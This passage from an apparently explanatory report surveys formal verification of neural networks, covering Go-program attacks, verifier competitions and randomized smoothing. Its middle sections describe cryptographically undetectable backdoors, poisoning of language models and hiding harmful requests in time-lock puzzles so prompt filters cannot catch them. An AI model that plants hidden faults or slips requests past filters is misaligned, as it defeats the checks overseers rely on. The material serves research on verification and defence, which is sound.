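Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, later cut the ring attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% by mixing transformer layers into a Go network. However, they measured this on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, and KataGo's first repair had already shown that performance against known attacks is a weak guide to performance against new ones.

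In August 2026 the Go champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing like fools, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He said this can work even when the program starts with a nine-stone advantage. His claim is anecdotal, but it suggests that the best programs still have the weakness.

Losing a game doesn't always indicate such a weakness. The top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). But Shin started with a two-stone handicap in his favour, which 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) describes as special treatment that earlier human challengers didn't get. A program that starts behind may lose to strong play without making any mistake that an ordinary player would avoid.

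In smaller games, researchers can compare a program with perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tests networks trained by self-play and search, the general method behind KataGo, on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take bites from a rectangle, and the one left with the poisoned corner loses. Exact solvers give the best moves in both games. The standard version played 60 full games in each of the three main settings (Connect Four and two sizes of Chomp board) and made at least one error in every game. Some of the Connect Four errors may only have delayed a win, because the solver ranks faster wins higher, but an error in Chomp gives away a winning position.

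Kong and colleagues also trained a version on the solver's answers. On a 10-by-11 Chomp board, it made no errors in 60 full games from the usual starting position, but it chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 positions reached by random play. A claim about "every legal position" would have to cover those positions too.

### Faults that no efficient search can find

The attacks on KataGo succeeded because the attackers could find inputs that made it fail. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can make such inputs practically impossible for anyone else to find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company plants a fault, known as a backdoor, and keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

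One construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. If certain digits of an application form a valid signature of the rest, the checker overrides the normal decision. Assuming that secure signatures exist, no efficient method can find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original without the secret key, so the bank cannot detect the change by testing the classifier with any practical number of queries.

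Even someone who reads the weights couldn't produce a bad input. The construction doesn't hide the signature checker, so a careful reader might recognise it and conclude that bad inputs exist, since every message has a valid signature. That reader would know that the system isn't safe on every input, but would have no counterexample.

A second construction hides the fault even from someone who can read the weights. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which the trainer draws the first layer of the network at random and trains only the final layer. The dishonest company follows this method on the bank's own data and changes only the random numbers, which it draws from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding the pattern to an input flips the decision. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as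 hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered network from an honest one, even with all the weights and training data.

The changes needed are also unusually small. For an input of d numbers, ordinary bad inputs tend to lie at a distance of around √d, while the planted ones lie at around d^ε for some small ε. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, these distances are 100 and about 2.5.

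### What an undetectable fault does to a proof

A sound verifier will not certify an altered network that has a bad input within the stated distance, even if the fault is undetectable, because the claim is false. Undetectable faults instead limit completeness, the verifier's ability to certify networks that are robust. If an efficient, sound verifier certified a reasonable share of unaltered networks, anyone could use it to distinguish them from the altered ones, which it would never certify. That would contradict the theorem, so any efficient, sound verifier must fail to certify almost every unaltered network from this training method, including any that are perfectly robust.

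This result is worse in one respect than the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks, because it concerns the typical output of a particular training method rather than the worst case. It is also narrower, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for random Fourier features and give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Most modern networks have all their layers trained extensively after initialization, and the paper leaves open whether a fault hidden in the initial random numbers could survive that training.

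The argument also assumes that the verifier receives only the finished network and its training data. If the bank supplies the random numbers and checks that the company used them, the company cannot plant the pattern this way. This check establishes where the network came from, but it doesn't prove the network safe, since an honestly trained network can still behave badly on some inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss averaging the network's output over random noise, which can neutralise small planted changes even if nobody detects them. A developer could instead choose a kind of network for which proofs are easier to find.

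Planting a fault is harder for an attacker who can only influence the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can convey the secret rule that triggers the fault only through the labels on training examples. If training on those examples teaches the network the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded for an easy rule, and both did no better than chance for a cryptographically hard one.

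The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the fault, and may not have any. The reconstructed rule is also only approximately right on inputs like the examples. It could help a developer find and remove a fault, but it can't prove that no bad input remains.

### Filters for prompts and answers

Developers of language models often add a filter that blocks harmful prompts before they reach the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on this approach. The main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a large, fixed amount of computation to open. An adversary hides a harmful request in such a puzzle and puts the puzzle inside a prompt that looks ordinary. A model that runs long enough can open the puzzle and follow the request. If secure time-lock puzzles exist, a filter that runs much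 faster than the model can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

Ball and colleagues prove that some models have this weakness, and they accept that the one they construct may be contrived. Their theorem requires the filter to let most innocent prompts through and those prompts to be highly varied. It doesn't cover a filter that accepts only fifty fixed commands, though few people would want a chatbot that restricted. They also prove versions in which the filter can run for longer than the model, but in those the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

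There is some evidence that real filters are also vulnerable. Großmann cites a 2026 study in which classifiers meant to detect hostile instructions to AI agents did little better than chance when the attacks manipulated the context.

Filtering the model's answers is easier in some cases and just as hard in others. Ball and colleagues note that a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise from the answer. They also show that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, in a setting where nobody can compute directly whether an answer is harmful.

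A filter without access to a model's internals can enforce any criterion that a program can check on each output, so Ball and colleagues go too far when they conclude that such filters cannot make a model safe. One such criterion is the text version of the folder rule, which allows delete commands only for paths that begin with "Drafts/". Even if the harness lets a time-lock puzzle through and the model opens it and tries to delete the tax records, the path check will refuse the command. For a criterion that no such check can decide, the proof has to cover the model itself. The theorems on filtering don't rule out such a proof, because they apply to filters that judge prompts and answers without access to the weights.

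## Proving the property for a trained network

Once a developer has chosen the environments, the safety property and the inputs an adversary may send, they still have to prove that the trained network satisfies the property. The standard tools are verifiers that read the network's weights and check open-loop properties. They calculate bounds on what each layer can output, and when the bounds are too loose to show whether a property holds, they split the problem into smaller parts and try again.

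### A network with two units

Consider a network with one input x and two ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Suppose the property is that f(x) is at most 1.5 for every x between 0 and 2. A verifier can work as follows:

1. Bound each unit. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
2. Bound the output. The difference is at most 2 − 0 = 2 and at least 0 − 1 = −1.
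3. Compare this bound with the property. Because 2 is more than 1.5, the bound proves nothing yet.
4. Split the range of x and repeat the calculation on each part.

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Bounds on f | Proves f ≤ 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | no |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | yes |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | no |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | yes |
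| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | yes |

The three successful parts cover the whole range, so the property holds. This procedure is called branch and bound. The original bound of 2 was too high because it combined the first unit's value at x = 2 with the second unit's value at x ≤ 1, and no single x gives both.

Splitting requires many parts when the property holds by only a small margin. Between 1 and 2, a part of width w gets an upper bound of 1 + w, so proving that f is at most 1.1 there takes ten parts, and proving that it is at most 1.001 takes a thousand. f is also at most 1 there, but this method can't prove that with any number of parts.

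Each extra input multiplies the number of boxes to check. Cutting each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and even halving the range of each one would give 2^3072 boxes.

### Keeping the linear terms

For x between 1 and 2, both units are on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. A verifier that keeps this formula, instead of only a range for each unit, gets exactly 1 without splitting any further.

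When a unit can be either on or off, no single linear formula is exact, but a straight line can still bound it. For every z, and any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz. For x between 0 and 2, ReLU(x) is simply x, so

f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 1) ≤ 2 − α.

A slope of 0 gives the old bound of 2, a slope of 0.5 gives 1.5, which is just enough, and a slope of 1 gives the exact answer. With a good slope, the verifier proves the property on the whole range in one step.

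The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the international competition in both 2025 and 2026, applies this idea to networks with millions of weights. Ladner and colleagues describe how it adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, a standard optimisation method, and runs the calculation on a graphics processor. When the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem and uses the extra conditions from each split to compute the next bounds.

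A verifier can also split on a unit instead of an input's range, treating "this unit is on" and "this unit is off" as separate cases. This is often better for images, which have thousands of inputs, because many units are stable and need no split. A unit is stable if the bounds already show that it is always on or always off for the inputs in question. For x between 0 and 2, ReLU(x) is stable and ReLU(x − 1) is not.

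### Every real number

The property of the two-unit network also holds for every real x:

- If x ≤ 0, both units are off and f(x) = 0.
- If 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, only the first unit is on and f(x) = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≥ 1, both units are on and f(x) = 1.

These three cases cover an infinitely long range, so an infinite domain does not by itself prevent a proof. The simple interval method fails on such a domain, however, because any finite split of the number line leaves a part that extends forever to the right. On that part, both units can output arbitrarily large numbers, so the intervals alone give no upper bound on the difference. The linear formula works because the two growing terms cancel.

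### Exact solvers and the number of pieces

An exact solver treats the on-off state of each uncertain unit as an unknown. Suppose a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Let y be the unit's output and let s be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Four linear conditions then describe the unit:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

If s is 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0. If s is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The solver looks for an input that meets all these conditions and breaks the property. It can use linear bounds to rule out large groups of on-off choices at once. If it rules out every choice, the property holds.

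Apart from rounding errors, such a solver is sound and complete if it has unlimited time. α,β-CROWN uses one for smaller networks. Bound propagation provides the solver's values for l and u, and tighter values let it discard more choices early.

The two-unit network has four on-off combinations, but one is impossible because x − 1 cannot be positive when x is negative. The other three are the linear pieces in the proof above. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so it has about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Most of these are impossible too, but the 50 units in the first layer alone can divide the five-dimensional input space into as many as 2,369,936 pieces, and each later layer can divide those pieces again.

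A simple construction shows how fast depth can multiply the pieces. The network

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so it has two pieces there. If its output goes into a second copy of g, the combination has four pieces, and each further copy doubles the number. Twenty copies contain only 40 units but have more than a million pieces.

Trained networks also become harder to verify as they grow, though less dramatically. In the experiment behind one of the 2026 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks on six image classifiers and ran out of time on 2,994. On one set of tasks, a wider network classified 85.37% of images correctly, compared with 83.54% for the standard one, but timeouts rose from 658 to 1,433 out of 10,000. The share of images classified correctly and certified by the verifier fell from 66.04%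 to 60.28%. The developers had trained both networks to make proofs easier, so ordinary networks of this size would probably do worse.

How hard a proof is also depends on how the weights represent a function. For x between 0 and 2, ReLU(x) equals

ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1.

Replacing the first unit of f with this expression leaves every output in that range unchanged, but swaps a stable unit for two unstable ones. A tool called ReluSplitter makes changes with this effect in larger networks to produce difficult tests for verifiers. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 tasks in the ReluSplitter benchmark, which also includes some unmodified networks. In 2026 it solved all 120 tasks in a revised version.

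### The 2025 competition

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition, and one withdrew during the evaluation. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, there were 16 regular benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants, and 9 extended ones. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. Besides the ACAS Xu properties, the tasks included these:

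- An image classifier gives the same label after small changes to the pixels.
- A network that predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part gives an answer in the expected range.
- A network that plans power flows never exceeds the limits of the grid by more than a set amount.

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular tasks, or about 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Of the 124 that it left unsolved, 96 involved image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. It also solved 606 of the 749 extended tasks. More than half of the unsolved extended tasks came from a single benchmark of small transformers.

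The number of wrong answers depended on how the organisers checked counterexamples. Under a strict check, the tools gave 62 wrong answers on the regular tasks. When the organisers allowed an error of up to one millionth in the network's output, the number rose to 495, because more counterexamples then counted against other tools' proofs. α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers under either check. SobolBox, which estimates the range of outputs from sampled inputs, gave 437 of the 495. Its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

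The tolerance also changed which tool scored highest. On one image benchmark of 200 tasks, a tool called NNV reported 190 proofs and got the top score under the strict rule. But α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29 of the tasks, so at least 19 tasks had both a reported proof and a counterexample. Under the tolerant rule, the organisers marked 19 of NNV's proofs wrong and its score for the benchmark fell to zero. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the mistakes.

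Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples to test whether tools falsely report proofs. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in all 50 tasks, but the tools NeuralSAT and CORA reported proofs for 12 and 18 of them. Neither tool lost points for these false reports under the strict rule, but under the tolerant rule their wrong-answer counts rose by exactly 12 and 18.

### The 2026 competition

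The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular tasks, or about 94%, and all 245 extended tasks. The percentages for the two years aren't directly comparable, because several difficult benchmarks, including the small transformers, moved into the regular group. These are some of its 2026 results:

| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
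|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

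Verifying ACAS Xu is now fast. Three tools solved all 186 tasks, and one of them, PyRAT, took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45. α,β-CROWN also solved 100 tasks translated from random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables. The translation is similar to the one used to prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so verifiers can solve puzzles of this size despite that worst-case result.

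The results also show roughly how much splitting helps. A deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and then calculates optimised linear bounds, but never splits the problem. It found nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 compared with 1,182) but far fewer proofs (544 compared with 1,982). SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which probably explains part of the gap.

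Wrong answers remained common outside the top three tools. Of the 1,135 wrong answers in 2026, 955 came from Agate, an early version of a new tool. Its developer found a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, and the tools in second and third place gave none.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks in the vision transformer benchmark, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most tasks with counterexamples that an attack could find. They warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so the extra 77 proofs need a separate check.

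### How far this reaches towards language models

Size alone doesn't prevent proofs about language models. The VGGNet-16 network has 138 million parameters, while GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million. But the 18 proofs for VGGNet-16 cover only small changes to particular images, and some allow only one pixel to change.

Proofs that cover every state exist for much smaller networks. In the benchmark of safety certificates for controllers, a network marks out a region of safe states, and the verifier must prove that the controlled system never leaves it. The check covers the whole bounded state space, so it can support a closed-loop guarantee like the one for vancomycin doses. The benchmark's systems have two to six state variables.

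The vision transformers in the competition use attention, as language models do, but they have only two or three layers. Their designers kept them small and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, because transformers are difficult to verify. Each task allows every colour value to change by at most 1/255. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 tasks unsolved.

The sentence classifiers use a language model to convert each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A small network with 128 hidden units then sorts these lists into two classes, and the verifier checks only this network, not the language model. One version recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and another handles medical queries. For each sentence, the designers generated reworded versions and drew the smallest box that contains all their lists of numbers. The property to prove is that the network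 puts every point in the box in the correct class.

A proof for one box doesn't cover a rewording whose numbers fall outside it, or the language model that produces the numbers. α,β-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties, but a point in the box that violates a property may not correspond to any real sentence.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds to all of GPT-2. For a given text, it tries to certify that the model's predicted next word, chosen from 50,257 word pieces, stays the same under small numerical changes. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of cases at a radius of 0.002, but some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2.0, the rate fell to 40%, and tests found no wrong certificates in 450 cases across GPT-2 and a smaller model.

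These certificates aren't proofs, because the factor of 2.0 was justified by tests on samples. They also concern very small numerical changes, whereas replacing one word with another usually changes the model's internal numbers much more. A universal claim about a chatbot would have to cover every text that fits in the context window.

The property must also be stated in a form that a verifier can process. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a research workshop, names scale as a serious problem for formal verification, but adds that semantic properties usually have no mathematical formula. "The label stays the same" can be written as a few inequalities on the network's outputs, but a faster verifier wouldn't be enough to prove "the answer gives no dangerous advice" because that property has no such formula.

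### Proofs that use the network's mechanism

A proof can be much shorter than a list of the network's linear pieces. The twenty copies of g together have more than a million pieces, but each copy maps any number between 0 and 1 to a number between 0 and 1. Checking this for one copy takes two cases, and induction then shows that the final output never exceeds 1.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find such facts in trained networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) used it to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers, which had a single attention layer and had learned to pick the largest of K numbers.

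The most direct proof runs the transformer on every possible list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, for example, that means 16,777,216 runs. A shorter proof can use the fact that the attention layer gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. For each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, this proof checks how strongly attention favours the larger one. It also checks that copying each number produces the right answer, and bounds how much the other numbers in the list could affect the result.

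That last bound must allow for the worst disturbance, even if it never happens, so the transformer may give the right answer on many lists for which the short proof cannot show it. Running the transformer on every list gives its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation, while the shorter proof gives a lower figure that is still guaranteed. Gross and colleagues tried proofs based on different amounts of understanding of the transformer, and found early evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs. They had little success shortening the part about copying.

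*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a verifier program that takes the network's weights and an explanation of how it works, and returns a guaranteed bound. A wrong explanation weakens the bound but doesn't make it false, because the program still has to allow for whatever the explanation leaves out. The tightness of the bound therefore also measures how well the explanation fits the network. The paper lists later work with this method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

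According to Gross and colleagues, the main obstacle is the part of the weights that has no apparent structure. If an explanation leaves an error of up to 0.1 in each layer, and each layer can double the error it receives, the worst-case error after ten layers is 102.3. In a real network, most of these errors might cancel, but a proof can't rely on that. Gross and colleagues suggest using estimates of typical errors instead, but these would not prove a universal claim.

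Their accuracy bounds don't cover every input either. A guaranteed accuracy of 95% leaves up to 5% of the inputs without a proof, and an adversary can choose from those. To prove a safety property, the same method would have to reach 100%.

### What AI provers change

AI has already made building a verifier much less work. Ladner and colleagues report that two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck took second place in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 of the regular tasks, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and gave no wrong answers.

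A verifier can have a clean record in a competition and still contain bugs. The organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network, but they have no equally simple check for a claim that no counterexample exists. Their long-term goal is to require verifiers to output a proof of each such claim. A small, trusted program could then check the proof, so it would matter much less whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier.

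AI agents can also write long mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2). According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days.

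Similar teams of agents could take over much of the work that makes mechanism-based proofs slow. They could study a network, propose an explanation of one of its parts, and test whether the explanation gives a useful bound. Many proposals would fail, but a sound checker would reject any false proof, so a failure would waste only computing time. They could also search for regions that a controlled system never leaves, which closed-loop proofs by induction need.

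Andrew Wiles completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so we know that one of manageable length exists. Nobody has a similar assurance for a safety property of a large network. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on the training examples, and it doesn't normally reward weights that are easy to reason about. A safety property may be true only because millions of unrelated weights happen to have suitable values, and its shortest proof may then be hardly shorter than checking every case one by one.

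A network that works well on new examples must have learned some regularities, which a proof might be able to use. But those regularities may hold only for typical inputs. KataGo was superhuman in ordinary play but still lost to the ring attack, so nobody could have proved that it never loses a winning position.

Cheaper labour helps little when a proof has to go through cases. If each additional unstable unit doubles the number of cases, making checks a million times cheaper lets us handle only about 20 more units on the same budget. Finding the right fact about a network's structure can save far more work, as the twenty copies of g show, but such a fact may not exist.

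AI agents may also find counterexamples more quickly, which would spare developers from trying to prove false claims. If the agents find neither a proof nor a counterexample, developers still don't know whether the system is unsafe or is safe but has no proof short enough to find.

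## Weakening the guarantee when the proof fails

An attempted proof can fail in two ways. The verifier may find a counterexample, which shows that the claim is false. Or it may run out of time or precision, in which case the claim may still be true.

Once a counterexample is found, more computation can't prove the claim. The developer has to change the system or make a weaker claim that excludes the counterexample. Suppose the shower valve lets through water at 47 °C when the hot supply is at 63 °C. A claim about supplies of up to 64 °C is then still false, like the original claim about supplies of up to 65 °C. Excluding only the exact input that failed is rarely enough, because the outputs of most networks change continuously and very similar inputs will fail too.

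After a timeout, the developer can keep whatever the verifier proved. If it split the inputs into 100 parts and proved the property on 97 of them, the property holds on those 97 and may also hold on the other three. The developer can also try to prove a looser property. For example, splitting the inputs into intervals could prove that the two-unit network's output is at most 1.001 but not that it is at most 1, although both are true.

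### Six ways to claim less

Suppose the maker of the valve wants to prove that the water never exceeds 45 °C in any bathroom with a hot supply of 50 to 65 °C, even if the temperature sensor is wrong by up to 2 °C. If the proof fails, the maker can weaken the claim in any of these ways:

| Change | Weaker claim | Failures it no longer excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer environments | The hot supply is at most 60 °C | Scalds in houses with hotter boilers |
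| A shorter time | The claim covers the first ten minutes | Scalds in the eleventh minute |
| Smaller input changes | The sensor is wrong by at most 0.5 °C | Scalds caused by a worse sensor |
| A milder criterion | The water stays at or below 48 °C | Water between 45 and 48 °C |
| A probability | At most one shower in a million exceeds 45 °C | Rare scalds, or frequent ones if real showers differ from the assumed ones |
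| An added assumption | Nobody flushes a toilet during the shower | Scalds after a flush |

Restricting the environments helps only if the remaining ones include those where the system is used. The proof for ACAS Xu at speeds above 1,000 feet per second was of little help, because hardly any permitted flight is that fast.

A guarantee for ten minutes doesn't automatically cover the next ten, because the proof assumed certain starting conditions, such as no very hot water in the pipe, and the shower may not meet them by then. If the developer can also prove that every ten-minute run ends in a permitted starting state, the guarantee repeats and covers any length of time.

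Limits on input changes are popular because they are easy to write down, but they often leave out the changes that matter. For example, a proof that covers a change of 1/255 in every colour value of an image doesn't cover fog. *Science of Safe AI* notes that research on attacks against vision systems often considers only small numerical changes to the image, while the practical problems come from rain, fog and objects that people have altered.

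An assumption about the surroundings has the same logical effect as removing environments, but it is easier to overlook because it often appears in the description of the method instead of the claim. For a family with one water pipe, a guarantee that a valve is safe if nobody flushes the toilet is much weaker than a guarantee that the valve is always safe.

### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for classifiers that are too large for the usual verifiers. It turns a classifier f into a new classifier g, which adds random noise to an input x and picks the class that f is most likely to give the noisy version. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an adversary can move x without changing g's answer.

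The noise added to each number follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that f gives the most likely class, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer after any change smaller than

radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. In an image with colour values from 0 to 1, an adversary limited to this radius could change 100 values by about 30/255 each.

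The proof considers the worst case, an f for which the adversary's shift would most reduce the probability of the original class. With two classes, this f separates them with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In the example, a shift of 1 could reduce that probability from 0.99 to 0.63, and a shift of 1.16 could reduce it to 0.5, at which point g's answer may change. The proof requires no assumptions about how f works, so a query-only verifier can use it.

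Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For a radius of 0.5, their best classifier gave the correct answer with a certificate on 49% of images. This fell to 37% for a radius of 1, 19% for 2 and 12% for 3. The noise also reduces accuracy on unaltered images, which was 67% for the classifier used at radius 0.5 and 44% for the one used at radius 3.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g. The original network f may change its answer after a tiny change to the image, so a developer who certifies g and then deploys f because it runs faster has no guarantee.

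The certificate also holds only with a stated confidence, because nobody can calculate pA and pB exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image. They allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong, so on average, at most one in a thousand certificates would be wrong. If the network assigns every copy the same class, 688 copies are enough to establish with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.99. But even if it assigns all 100,000 copies the same class, the certified radius is only about 1.9 when σ is 0.5, although the true radius may be far larger.

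In practice, g also has to estimate the most likely class from a limited number of copies, and it gives no answer if the vote is too close. The certificate rules out a change in the most likely class, but an adversary can still prevent an answer by moving the image to a point where two classes are nearly tied.

Language models are harder to smooth. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that normally distributed noise has no clear meaning for text, because a number such as 0.3 can't be added to a word. Image inputs to models that also read text are easier to handle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models that generate answers and reports certified protection against recent attacks of this kind. It notes that the usual tens or hundreds of thousands of samples per input are impractical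 for such large models, and studies how much protection remains with fewer.

### Sending a file outside the company

A developer may also have to accept a probabilistic guarantee because part of the system is unreliable. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that redacts sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B, and emails it to another company. File A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1.

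If these three events are independent, data from A survives with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability that the combined file is sensitive is then

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But the events may not be independent. The tool might fail only on files like A, so that data from A survives with probability 0.1. If it survives only when B is clean, the two probabilities add up to 0.3. No other relationship between the events gives a higher figure, so 30% is a sound upper bound. A monitor that blocks emails with a risk of 30% or more would stop this one if it used that bound, but would let it through if it assumed independence.

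The danger of assuming independence is clearer when the same redaction tool is run twice. If each run fails with probability 0.1 and the failures are independent, both runs fail with probability 0.01. But if the tool misses a name the first time because it doesn't recognise it as a name, it will miss it again, and the probability is still 0.1.

Calculating the exact worst case requires considering every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. This can make the bound too high but never too low. In tests on recorded agent runs, the calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

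On a set of shell-command tasks with a 20% risk limit, the method blocked every run whose worst-case risk was over the limit and no others. A simulation that assumed independence caught 60% of the runs over the limit. Most of that gap arose because the simulation drew each probability at random from its permitted range, not because it assumed independence. When it used the top of each range instead, it caught 95.8%. These results are limited because the probabilities were randomly generated, the tasks were small enough to solve exactly, and the tests checked whether the method agreed with the exact worst case, not whether it prevented real leaks.

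The bound becomes less useful as runs get longer. If an agent merges 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that at least one is sensitive is 50 × 2% = 100%, compared with about 64% if the files are independent. A monitor would then block every such email unless the developer knows enough about how the files are related to justify a lower figure.

### Ten thousand trials for a robot

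Buyers of a trained controller often can't see its weights, so they can only test it. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) propose an acceptance test for them in *CORE-RL*. They trained controllers with four methods on each of three simulated robot tasks, and ran each of the 12 controllers for 10,000 episodes. An episode counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete its task or its total safety cost exceeded 100. A controller passed if the 90% upper confidence bound on its failure probability was at most 5%.

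Only two of the 12 passed without added noise, with upper bounds of 1.04% and 3.28%. Another failed in 4.60% of its episodes, which is below the allowed rate, but it did not pass because its upper bound was 5.10%. Counting both kinds of failure was important because one controller for a four-legged robot completed its task in 98.5% of episodes but broke the safety limit in 99.8%.

GS and colleagues then added noise to find each controller's operating domain. One controller that had passed earlier still passed when its actions had noise equal to 10% of their range, with a bound of about 3.4%. When its sensor readings also had 10% noise, it failed in 68% of episodes. A buyer could accept this controller for a robot with imprecise motors and good sensors. However, the statistics cover only the tested noise levels, and extending them to the levels in between requires an extra assumption, such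 as that failures never become more common when noise decreases.

This guarantee is weaker than a universal claim. It applies only in the simulator and allows one failure in 20 episodes. Its safety criterion is also mild. The test permits a cost of up to 100, whereas the training methods that penalised unsafe behaviour aimed for at most 25. If each unsafe moment adds one unit of cost, a robot could have 100 of them and still pass.

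The same trials gave almost no information about minimum performance. One controller earned an average reward of 21.7, but the guaranteed lower bound on its average was −278. The formula allows for the full range of rewards possible in an episode, and that range was enormous compared with the rewards the robots earned.

### Certifying one step at a time

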